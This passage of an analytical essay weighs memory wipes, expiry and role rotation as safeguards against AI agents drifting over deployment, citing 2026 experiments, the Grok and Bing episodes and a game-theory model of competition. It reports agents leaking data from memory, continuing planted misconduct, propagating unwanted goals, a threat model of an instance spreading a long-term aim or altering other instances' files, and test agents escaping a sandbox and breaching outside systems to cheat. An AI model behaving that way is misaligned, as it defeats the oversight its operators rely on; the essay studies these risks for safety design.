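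*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The researchers ran a web-browsing agent three times on the same tasks in the same order, and each run built its own memory. They tried two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks, and compared the spread in success rates across the three runs with that of three runs without memory.

The spread was larger with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with one of the memory methods. Ye and colleagues attribute this to chance differences that compound. A run that happens to fail an early task writes a different lesson from one that succeeds, and that lesson then affects later tasks.

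Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and a success rate is a poor measure of an instance's priorities. Two sales instances could close the same number of deals even if only one of them waits for approval. The result is still direct evidence that identical copies doing identical work can grow less alike when they keep memories.

Copies can also diverge when they experience the same events in different orders. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), agents learned from the same five episodes in three different orders. One method adopted four, three or two changes to the agent's stored skills, depending on the order. Two copies that serve the same five customers in different orders might therefore learn different lessons.

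Alisch and colleagues cite *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) as evidence that agents which start out similar develop distinct personalities, as measured by tests. The study's ten identical agents ran on Llama 2 and began with no personality or memories. They moved around a grid, exchanged messages with nearby agents and kept their own memories.

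Alisch and colleagues ran a society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. Although the agents could write different memories each time, 32 of 37 measures of the society and its members' behavior came out about the same. But these measures don't show how far the ten copies of any one agent diverged from each other.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Entropy in Conversational AI*, tested whether agents that start in the same state diverge when given different inputs, and found no clear effect. Over 24 turns, the writing styles of paired agents diverged by only 0.003 more than chance on the scale used (95 percent confidence interval −0.011 to 0.019). The agents used a very small model, and their "memory" was a short list of numbers that influenced which reply the system chose, so the result is weak evidence about instances that read pages of their own notes.

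### Evidence on how often to wipe

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's behavior changes as its memory grows. They simulated office work at a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions in each, and also used real emails from the energy company Enron. After every 200 interactions, they froze the agent's memory and gave it the same 40 test requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory but unsafely with it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something it remembered. In a typical violation, an assistant answers one diabetic patient's question using another patient's records.

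Violations in the two simulated offices rose to between 30 and 50 percent of test requests with memory systems that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent with a system that favored recent ones. The researchers chose test requests that had caused a violation in at least one system during a pilot, so the rates would be much lower in everyday use. The upward trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests. It mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its sequence.

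Each frozen memory shows roughly how an instance would behave if its last wipe had been that many interactions ago. On this evidence, frequent wipes would prevent many violations, but so would an expiry rule that keeps only recent records. The violations mostly involved leaked, outdated or wrongly combined information, so they don't show whether an instance's priorities change at the same rate.

The researchers also tested agents that write their own memory files, including OpenClaw. Each agent's memory contained a note about a routine task that would expose passwords or other credentials if the agent did it carelessly. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) of ordinary, unrelated work records. In all seven combinations of model and software, the agents exposed credentials more often as these records grew, and none pointed out the danger. A large volume of harmless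 notes can therefore make an agent less safe, perhaps because it makes a safety instruction less prominent.

To measure how memory affects violations, a company would need to give the same requests to an instance with memory and to a fresh one. Watching whether violations increase over time isn't enough. On the Enron emails, they rose for agents with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron approached collapse.

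No study published by late 2026 appears to have followed identical instances through months of different work and measured how far their conduct diverged. None appears to have compared wipes at different intervals either. The formula for the best reset interval therefore lacks its main input, the rate at which instances drift.

The missing experiment would start many copies from one tested state, put them in different jobs, and wipe some every day, some every month and some never. It would regularly give all of them the same test requests, and it would need many requests. Suppose every copy really lets through 2 improper discounts per 100 test requests. With 100 requests each, about 95 percent of the copies would score between 0 and 4 by chance alone, and researchers could easily conclude that some had diverged to a true rate of 0 and others to 4. With 2,000 requests each, about 95 percent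 would score between 1.4 and 2.6 per 100, which is precise enough to distinguish chance variation from a change that large.

### What a wipe removes

If the weights have not changed, deleting an instance's memories and context undoes all the effects in these experiments. Shao and colleagues' programming agent would again refuse 99.4 percent of harmful requests, its rate without memories. Keeping the memories but telling the agent to treat them as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals only from 54.4 to 66.9 percent.

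A wipe should also change conduct immediately. Alisch and colleagues exchanged two agents' memories and conversations and restarted their simulated society, and each agent began to behave like the other on its next turn. But a wipe won't have this effect if the fresh instance then reads the same material somewhere else.

Some systems restart agents but deliberately keep their memory files. In the system described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a programming agent's session restarted every hour, because after a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into idle loops. Five minutes before each restart, the system prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read. The agent gets a fresh context and can continue its work, but any bad habit it has written down also continues.

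Shared code and documents can have the same effect even if nobody intends them as memory. After a wipe, the sales instance will still find the altered offer template and its old offers, and it may copy them, as models did in the experiment by Choi and colleagues.

Researchers have begun to test whether models continue more serious misconduct. They give a model the record of a half-finished task in which an AI agent has already done something wrong, and check whether the model continues the misconduct, corrects it or reports it. In early results, leading models sometimes continued it. These tests are hard to interpret because a model may recognize that the researchers planted the record, or may continue because it is playing along with an established role.

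In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that unwanted goals persisted in 71 percent of runs when an agent's memory feature was on, and in 11 percent after it was removed.

Wiping an instance's notes does not undo any updates it has made to its weights. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated, and all had become less safe. One agent that operated a computer had stopped avoiding phishing sites, which it had recognized before the training. In one model, a short round of extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the level before self-training. The reliable remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the weights.

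### Public text and the Grok episode

A company can return its own files and weights to an earlier state, but not the rest of the internet. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Mallen, in a 2026 argument published by Redwood Research, uses this as an example of a stray character trait spreading among instances during deployment.

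xAI's own account puts more of the blame on a change that the company made. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped into Grok's prompt and led it to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours and that xAI then removed the old code. The instruction made Grok sensitive to what it read, and the posts supplied the content. Wiping individual instances would not have helped, because each new one would have received the same instruction and read similar posts.

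On July 15, xAI disclosed a smaller problem that shows more clearly how new instances can pick up a trait from public text. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison, when users asked the newer model Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. An instance with no memories could pick up the name this way. xAI responded by changing the model's prompts.

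Neither case involved an instance with a plan. Mallen's main concern is still an instance that acquires a long-term aim, perhaps from an unusually ambitious task, and spreads it to other instances. Even without a shared memory store, it could influence them through shared code or public text. A more capable instance might break into the company's systems and change other instances' prompts or memory files.

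Mallen thinks this could become possible sooner than the more familiar danger of a model that hides a bad aim throughout training. Such a model would have to hide its aim during most of its developer's tests, whereas an aim that first appears during deployment would not exist yet when those tests took place.

The main counterargument is that current models are too bad at planning and at hiding their actions to carry this out. Anthropic made a version of this argument about its model Claude Mythos, and Mallen largely agrees with it but expects it to stop holding soon. Mallen also doubts two arguments that a company might then use instead. The first is that earlier deployments had no such problem, which is weak evidence about a more capable model. The second is that an instance would try at a random moment and get caught, to which Mallen replies that it might wait for a good opportunity.

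The counterargument is also weaker since July 2026, when agents in separate runs of an OpenAI cybersecurity test coordinated without any official shared memory. They escaped from their test environment, shared what they had found through files online and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, not to spread a lasting aim.

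A company that wants a wipe to work should therefore decide in advance what else to restore besides the memory. To keep instances from picking up habits from old work, it can restore templates, instruction files and shared code from the same date as the tested state, or have someone review what has changed since. These steps may not be enough if an instance deliberately interferes with other systems, because it may change things that the company doesn't think to check. Limits on what such an instance can access and alter matter more than how often the company clears its memory.

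## What competence each safeguard costs

The competence lost to a reset is the difference between how well an instance works with its accumulated memory and how well it works without it. To measure this, a company could give the same 50 customer requests, in the same order, to two copies of the sales instance. One copy keeps its state between requests (a *stateful* run), and the other starts each request fresh (a *stateless* run). If the first handles 44 requests correctly and the second handles 38, resetting after every request lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points. The two runs must also use the same model, tools and time limit, or something other than memory could explain the difference. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends such comparisons because recalling facts correctly does not necessarily improve later work.

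The cost can be negative. If the fresh copy does better, the memory was doing harm and a reset makes the instance more competent.

### Research tasks with and without earlier experience

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for machine-learning research. In each task, an agent had some data and 30 minutes to find the best solution it could, such as a forecast of electricity use or an equation that fits noisy measurements. The agent could submit several solutions but had to choose one as final, and the researchers later scored all of them from 0 to 100 on hidden data. There were nine families of three to five related tasks, so a lesson from one task could help with the next. The comparison left out the first task in each family, where the agent had no earlier experience to draw on, and so covered 32 tasks per agent.

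The stateful agents kept their conversation, code and results from task to task. The stateless agents began each task in a new session with an empty workspace. To measure speed as well as quality, the researchers calculated

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j\le t} r_j\,dt,$$

where $B$ is the time budget, $r_j$ is the score of solution $j$, and $t_j$ is the time at which the agent finished it. This measure, which can be called search efficiency, is the average over the whole half hour of the best score so far, counting as zero until the first valid solution. An agent that produces a solution worth 80 points after 15 minutes and never improves it gets 40. If it had produced the same solution after 7.5 minutes, it would have got 60.

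| Agent | Gain in search efficiency from keeping state | Minutes to first valid solution (stateful / stateless) | Final score, stateless | Gain in final score from keeping state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | 7.7 / 16.3 | 70.3 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | 6.1 / 8.5 | 80.5 | −0.8 |
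| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | 8.4 / 9.2 | 72.9 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently when they kept their state, mostly because they started producing solutions sooner. Kimi K3 had its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier. Because its solutions scored about 73 points, having one for an extra 9.2 of the 30 minutes added about 22 points, roughly its whole gain. When the researchers measured each run from its first valid solution, the gains of four agents fell to between −1.1 and 1.5 points. Sonnet 4.6 kept 6.6 points because its first solutions were also better. After they subtracted the quality of the first solution too, no agent kept an advantage, so experience helped the agents get started but didn't make them better at improving a solution.

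The stateful agents' lead therefore shrank over the time budget. Their best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through, 15.7 at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters, and 1.2 at the deadline.

Only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions with earlier experience, and about 6.6 points of its 7.6-point gain came from two of the nine task families (finding equations and forecasting energy use). It gained 1.3 points on the median task. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which did best without earlier experience, did slightly worse with it. Opus 5's final solution was better with its state than without it on only 34 percent of tasks.

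The researchers ran each comparison once for four of the agents and three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, whose gain in search efficiency varied by up to 7.1 points between runs. The gains of 3.0 and 6.1 points could therefore be largely chance, but those above 20 points are too large for that. The stateless agents also lost all their earlier code, so a company that clears an instance's notes but leaves its files in place would probably lose less.

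### Short jobs and long jobs

For this kind of work, a reset acts like a delay at the start. Fresh agents took about 5 minutes longer on average to produce a first valid solution. That delay matters a lot if someone needs a usable forecast within 10 minutes, but hardly at all if the agent has all day. Qin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-Sol on one family with budgets of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. With more time, the advantage of keeping state shrank in both search efficiency and final score.

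Even a short job can lose little time to a reset if there is little to relearn, as in checking invoices. Resets are more disruptive when a job needs a lot of preparation relative to the time available. A company could measure the preparation time for each job and use it as the relearning term $L$ in the earlier calculation of the best reset interval.

On a long job, the best time to reset memory is between tasks. Qin and colleagues never interrupted a task, so their figures don't cover a scheduled reset halfway through one. KC and Budathoki's experiment on handovers gives some idea of the effect, since agents needed far more steps to finish another agent's work when they had no record of it.

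An agent may also lose more competence in a reset if it has a longer history. In the three families of artificial classification problems, four of the five agents gained more from their state on every later task than on the first. But no family had more than five tasks, far less experience than a sales instance would have after three months.

Machine-learning research is also only one kind of work. *Continual Learning Bench*, by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), tests agents on software engineering, signal processing, epidemic forecasting, database queries, strategic games and demand forecasting. Database queries and demand forecasting are closer to ordinary office work than machine-learning research is, and may depend more on details of one organization that a fresh instance can't guess.

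A company that plans regular resets also needs to know how fast an instance recovers, which its average performance may not show. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) ranked simple memory methods by their accuracy over a long history and by how well they recovered after a change. On one set of conversations with interruptions, the methods that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank slightly lower on recovery (a correlation of −0.30). This tendency was weaker on another set. The methods found relevant text by matching words, so the result may not apply to more advanced memory systems.

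### Facts that an instance can't rediscover

A reset lowers performance far more on questions about past conversations than it did in the research tasks, because a fresh agent can, given time, work out a forecasting method again but not a customer's delivery address. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such questions with and without access to the history. On one test, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6 percent correctly with no history and 90.0 percent when it could search the original conversations. On two harder tests, searching raised its score from 28.5 to 48.4 percent and from 8.5 to 34.5 percent.

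A better model doesn't remove this loss. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 9.0 percent on the first test without the history, so GPT-5.6 Luna's extra ability added less than 9 points there. The researchers chose questions that depend on past conversations, but an instance's ordinary work would include many requests that don't.

AgingBench, a benchmark for agents that work over many sessions, includes a test of a single memory wipe. Its *Reference & methodology*, which documents an earlier version, describes an assistant that handled a mix of personal tasks and had its history erased at session 4. The assistant never caught up with a control that kept its history, and its final recall score was 0.083, compared with 0.250 for the control. Even the control had lost most of what the test asked about. The scores equal 1 in 12 and 3 in 12, so they may come from very few questions.

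### Moving a memory to another model

A company may also want to keep its memory store but change the model that uses it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of AgingBench, which tests this over 50 sessions by replacing the model that maintains the memory when it reaches session 30. The paper leaves tests of memory wipes and of switching to a different memory system for future work.

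The effect of switching models depended on how much the new model rewrote. Systems that stored original passages or separately extracted facts lost at most 3 percent of their stored facts because of the switch. The switch had a larger effect on a notebook that the model edited itself. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the share of early facts still present at session 50 was 18 percentage points lower than if GPT-6 Luna had continued. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, the share was 21 points higher than if GPT-4o-mini had continued.

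He et al. had one model build a memory and another answer questions from it. Changing the answering model affected the scores of many memory systems more than it affected the score of plain search over the original conversations. Original records are therefore easier to move between models than records that one model has rewritten. Keeping the originals also protects against a model's own mistakes. In one AgingBench run, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left 5.

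### How consolidation can make an agent worse

Consolidation is often presented as a way to keep an agent's experience without keeping all its records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation on puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. They chose 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, then showed the model the correct solutions and had it repeatedly rewrite a set of general lessons drawn from those solutions.

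Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5 percent of the puzzles over ten runs. Its average was 55.1 percent after going through the solutions once and 38.5 percent after ten rounds. The first drop is within ordinary variation between runs, but the second is much larger. After ten rounds, it failed the same 13 puzzles in every run, although it had been able to solve all of them without help.

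In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 attempted 19 puzzles that it had always solved without memory. After ten rounds in which it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10. (The failure rate is 54 percent in the paper's abstract but 47 percent in its chart.) When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds. The solutions were equally good in both cases, so the damage came from updating the lessons one puzzle at a time.

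Consolidated memory often helps at first. On a simulated shopping site, one method scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but only 0.20, the same as with no memory, with lessons from 128. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the scores of stronger models that could inspect, revise and delete their own memories while working through ARC-AGI puzzles. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each model solved.

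| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The best result is the highest of several measurements, so some later decline would be likely by chance alone, but the declines of 10 to 22 points are large. According to the paper's caption for these results, every model fell to or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above that score. A wipe after 400 steps would therefore have lowered Sonnet 5's score by about 8 points, left GLM 5.2's unchanged, and raised those of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 10 points each. A company would have to test its own instances to know whether a wipe will help or hurt.

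To find out which kind of update hurt performance, the researchers restricted how GPT-5.4 could change its lessons. It scored 43.2 percent when it could rewrite old entries and 64.0 percent when it could only add and delete them. When it could only add entries, it scored 50.0 percent if it could see the old ones and 70.0 percent if it couldn't. It scored 76.6 percent when it kept the original records without consolidating them. These results favor expiry, because deleting entries preserved far more competence than rewriting them.

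Combining lessons from different kinds of work also lowered performance. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 15 tasks in a row in a simulated science laboratory. One version wrote lessons only from the current task, and another consolidated lessons from all the tasks so far. The second version finished 203 points behind. According to a language model's review, it also accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast as the first.

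A company with one shared memory faces a similar risk. The lesson "Get confirmation before acting" may work well in audit but poorly for a sales instance answering a simple question about delivery times. However, this experiment tested one agent's memory, not a store shared by several. In another test, consolidating memories from each type of task separately worked better than consolidating them together, so a company could keep separate sections for sales and audit in the same store. It could also consolidate many sessions at once, as Anthropic's dreaming feature does, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that feature.

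### Keeping raw records after a reset

Original records can be as useful as the lessons a model writes from them. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 percent of the time with no memory and 90 percent with all its earlier logs in its context. With consolidated lessons, it succeeded 58 to 85 percent of the time, depending on which of four versions it used. Zhang and colleagues made seven such comparisons with different models, on household tasks and on tasks using everyday apps. Some version of the original logs scored highest in five of them, and consolidated lessons scored highest in the other two, both on the app tasks. In one of those two, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 percent with one set of lessons, 66 percent with all the logs and 68 percent with no memory.

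He and colleagues compared 11 dedicated memory systems with plain search over the original conversations, using three models and three tests. A dedicated system scored higher in only 9 of the 99 comparisons. They call the questions that plain search answers but a memory system misses the *memory tax*, and the opposite cases the *memory benefit*. Letting three of the systems search the original conversations as well raised their scores on one test by 3.0 to 9.2 points. When agents reused experience from earlier tasks, distilled lessons sometimes beat the original records in website tasks, but several methods did worse when the agent had to use software tools.

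Searching raw records becomes less reliable as similar facts accumulate. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna answered 62 percent of factual questions correctly at session 50 when it searched the original passages, and 94 percent when it had the whole history in its context. It scored 87 percent with a notebook it had maintained, but only 2 percent with a short summary it kept rewriting. When the search failed, the agent usually gave a plausible wrong answer, such as another person's details, instead of responding that it didn't know.

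Raw records also contain every old version of a fact. When GPT-6 Luna searched them, it gave outdated answers for 54 percent of the facts that had changed, compared with 6 percent when it used its notebook. If finance has raised the discount limit from 15 percent to 20 percent, a short list of current rules may be safer than searching every past conversation about discounts.

After a reset, the company could give the fresh sales instance a searchable archive of original records and a short, reviewed list of current facts. The archive would restore the delivery addresses and much of the customers' history. But it would also contain the offers sent before approval, and Choi and colleagues found that models copy habits from records of earlier work. The company should therefore let the instance search orders and addresses freely, but have a reviewer prepare any lessons from past negotiations.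 The instance would then have less to relearn, and it wouldn't see dozens of examples of the habit the reset was meant to remove.

### What customers report

Anthropic's announcement of memory for Managed Agents quotes much larger gains than most of these experiments showed. Rakuten reported 97 percent fewer first-pass errors, 27 percent lower cost and 34 percent lower latency. Wisedocs reported that memory made document verification 30 percent faster. Such gains are plausible where the same problem recurs, because one note about a common fault in a form could prevent thousands of errors.

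Anthropic's announcement doesn't give Rakuten's original error rates, the number of tasks or a comparison with a matched agent without memory. A 97 percent reduction could mean going from 100 errors per 1,000 tasks to 3, or from 1 error per 1,000 to 3 per 100,000. If Rakuten also changed its model or instructions, memory may account for only part of the improvement. Anthropic also chose which customers to feature, and was unlikely to include companies whose agents got worse.

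First-pass errors also occur at the stage of work where Qin and colleagues found that earlier experience helped most. An agent without memory might correct many of those errors on a second attempt, at some extra cost, so the figure doesn't show how much better the finished work was.

Rakuten's gain does not show that its agents need to remember everything continuously. Ten lessons might account for most of the gain, in which case Rakuten could put them in a tested, read-only file and still reset its agents every day. To find out, it would need to compare three groups on the same tasks: agents with full memory, fresh agents with no notes, and fresh agents with only the tested lessons. If the third group did nearly as well as the first, Rakuten could reset its agents often and lose very little competence.

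### The costs side by side

Studies have measured the loss of competence most directly for resets. That loss is harder to estimate for shared memory and role rotation because few experiments involve several instances doing different jobs, and none of these studies directly tests Hanson's argument that specialists outperform a single all-rounder.

| Safeguard | What it discards | Work that suffers most | What the evidence measures directly | What is inferred |
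|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to a state without the instance's own records | Context and private notes | Urgent jobs with much to relearn; work that depends on facts about particular people | Qin and colleagues: 3.0 to 21.3 points of search efficiency, but about 1 point of final quality on average. He and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna's score on one test of past conversations was 17.6 percent without the history and 90.0 percent with it | The cost after months of work, or of a reset in the middle of a task |
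| Reset that keeps raw records | Context and the instance's own lessons | Work with many similar or frequently changing facts | Zhang and colleagues: original logs gave the best score in 5 of 7 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues: GPT-6 Luna's search gave outdated answers about 54 percent of changed facts | Whether reviewers can keep useful facts while leaving out bad habits |
| Expiry | Entries that are old, unused or linked to poor results | Rare tasks, such as the yearly chemical shipment | Xiong and colleagues: deleting unused records cost at most 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues: adding and deleting lessons scored 64.0 percent, against 43.2 percent for rewriting them | How often a company would lose a rare but important rule |
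| Canonical memory | Differences between private notes, and details lost when notes are merged | Specialized roles whose lessons don't apply elsewhere | Zhang and colleagues: consolidating lessons across 15 tasks put one agent 203 points behind | Whether many instances sharing a store would suffer the same loss |
| Rotation | Nothing from the stores, but familiarity with a role if a fresh instance takes over | Long projects and roles that need much background | KC and Budathoki: a new agent needed 99 steps to finish a task without notes and 41 with a full log | The cost of regular moves between unrelated roles, and the value of long specialization |

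## Whether competition would wear resets away

A company may judge that monthly resets do more good than harm and still give them up because its rivals don't reset. Memory helps customers immediately, since an agent that remembers a delivery address doesn't have to ask for it again. The harm that resets prevent is rare, may take months to appear, and often falls partly on other people. So if only one company resets its agents, it loses customers now to avoid a problem it might never have had.

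Resets could also disappear without anyone deciding to end them. For example, the sales department might ask to skip a monthly reset because it is in the middle of negotiating with a large client. If nothing goes wrong, the next exception is easier to get, and after a year or two the reset might happen only when someone remembers it.

### Two companies selling the same agent

In an example with invented numbers, two companies sell similar AI sales agents, and each earns $10 million a year if both reset their agents' memory or neither does. If only one company lets its agents keep their memory, some customers move to it, so it earns $13 million and its rival earns $6 million.

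Each company that keeps memory also has a 5 percent chance per year of a serious incident caused by drift. An incident costs that company 40 million dollars. It also costs the other company 40 million, because customers lose trust in all such agents. On average, keeping memory therefore costs a company 2 million a year and its rival another 2 million. The table gives one company's expected yearly profit in millions of dollars.

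| | Rival resets | Rival keeps memory |
|---|---|---|
| Company resets | 10 | 4 |
| Company keeps memory | 11 | 6 |

Each company earns more by keeping memory, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep memory and earn 6 million each, although they would earn 10 million each if both reset. Each company considers what its own drift costs it but ignores what that drift costs the other.

Managers who underestimate the risk of keeping memory may not learn otherwise from experience. A company that keeps memory has an 86 percent chance of going three years without an incident, and by then its managers may have concluded that resets were unnecessary.

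A regulator could change the result by fining companies for incidents. With a fine above 20 million dollars, resetting becomes the better choice for a company whose rival resets. Above 40 million, resetting is better whatever the rival does. Between those amounts, each company does best by copying the other, so they could settle on either policy. If the regulator detects only half of all incidents, the fines have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

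Customers could have the same effect if enough of them preferred agents that are regularly reset. Suppose a company that kept memory while its rival reset earned only 11 million before incidents, and the rival still earned 9 million. After incidents, a company would then earn more by resetting, whether its rival reset (10 million against 9) or kept memory (7 million against 6). But customers can see at once whether an agent remembers an address, while they would need test results to find out whether it has drifted.

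In this example, a company gains from keeping memory only if the customers it wins or retains by doing so are worth more than the 2 million that drift costs it. For jobs in which a reset hardly affects the work, few customers would leave over resets, so competition would give companies little reason to drop them.

### The limits on Bing conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, at first without limiting the length of conversations. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after a week of public testing, conversations of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to repeat itself or answer in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft thought the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

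Journalists and researchers had published conversations in which the chatbot seemed emotional or revealed internal information. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model and that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns.

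This was a reset in the strict sense, since each new conversation began from the same starting state. Microsoft began to relax the limits within a week. In *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, Endicott describes a backlash on social media and a new limit of 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. Microsoft then added a counter that showed users when the next reset was coming, and repeated that it intended to raise the limits.

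On March 8, the limits rose to 10 and 120. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) quotes Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi, who said that steady progress on quality had given the company the confidence to expand its testing. The limits were 15 and 150 by March 14, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023), and 20 and 200 by March 31, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reports that they reached 30 and 300 on June 1.

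Microsoft returned to 15 turns, the length at which it had first noticed trouble, in less than four weeks, and allowed 30 in less than four months. In early May, it also listed access to past chats among users' most requested features, announced a chat history, and said it was exploring ways to carry context from one chat into the next.

The episode fits the erosion argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Microsoft fixed much of the problem and no longer needed such a strict limit. Without figures on how often long conversations still went wrong, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase the fixes justified. Assuming the first limit was right and starting again did as much harm as before, the earlier formula for the best reset interval justifies an interval six times as long only if the harm from drift per turn fell to one thirty-sixth of its original level.

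Bing's failures were also unusually easy to see, because they appeared within an hour and users posted them online. If user pressure can loosen a reset that prevents public embarrassment, a reset that prevents slow, hidden changes will probably have even less support.

### From saved notes to agents that are always on

ChatGPT originally carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI began testing a memory feature with a small share of users in February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). It extended the feature to free, paid and business users that September. In April 2025, ChatGPT began using all of a paying user's past conversations as well as saved notes, and a lighter version reached free users in June.

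Expiry might have addressed a weakness in the first notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that saved memories tended to go stale and become wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI released a background process that keeps rewriting them instead (Gangwar (2026) covers the launch in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). When a trip ends, the process keeps the memory but changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

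Companies that sell memory to other businesses have a further reason to promote it. Anthropic says task completion rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, when its agents used dreaming. A competitor that wiped its agents' memories every night would have to explain to law firms why it didn't offer a similar gain.

Agents that work continuously came next. SpaceXAI began testing Grok Bot on August 11, 2026, and Meta released Muse on September 8, according to Soha's *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026). On September 29, OpenAI announced its own always-on agents, called dots, in *Introducing dots*, bringing the total to three such products in seven weeks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes dots as a perceived response to Muse, which had an estimated 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. A dot keeps its context when the user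 moves from ChatGPT to the workplace chat service Slack.

A new dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user and then learns how they like to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Since November 18, 2026, companies on the enterprise plan have had dots unless an administrator opts out, whereas before then an administrator had to enable them. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

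Most of these releases came with controls, but the controls leave it to users or administrators to decide what the agent forgets.

| Release | What the agent keeps | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, saved memories in ChatGPT, 2024 | Notes made during conversations | Off switch, deletion of single memories or all of them, temporary chats without memory, off switch for a whole enterprise |
| OpenAI, chat history in ChatGPT, 2025 | Insights from past conversations | Separate off switches for saved memories and chat history |
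| Anthropic, memory for Managed Agents, April 2026 | Files that agents write and can share | Audit log, return to earlier versions, removal of text from the history, read-only stores |
| OpenAI, new version of dreaming in ChatGPT, June 2026 | A profile that the system updates by itself | Summary page where users can correct details |
| Soha on dots, September 2026 | Context from ChatGPT and the user's connected apps | Rules that allow or forbid particular actions, and a view of background activity |

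Memory controls are better for agents in businesses than for consumer products. A developer using Managed Agents can trace a memory to the session that produced it, while a ChatGPT user sees a summary. OpenAI admits that users can't see everything, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. In the original version of ChatGPT's memory, deleting a conversation did not delete the memories taken from it.

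Neither OpenAI's 2024 announcement nor Anthropic's 2026 one mentions an expiry date for memories. GitHub did set one for Copilot with its 28-day rule. OpenAI has a narrower rule for its web browser, Atlas. It deletes its summaries of visited pages within 7 days, but only after using them to update longer-lasting memories.

This history shows that companies steadily added memory, first as an option and then increasingly as an automatic feature. It is weaker evidence that competition wears away safeguards. ChatGPT's early lack of memory was a product limitation, not a precaution against drift, so OpenAI didn't have to abandon a safeguard to add memory. A company without rivals might also have added memory because its users wanted it. But a company that introduced regular resets in 2027 would be taking away something its customers already have.

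### Why forgetting can pay

Shulman expected competition to favour resets. People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, bored or distracted. An operator could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy before it tired. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour.

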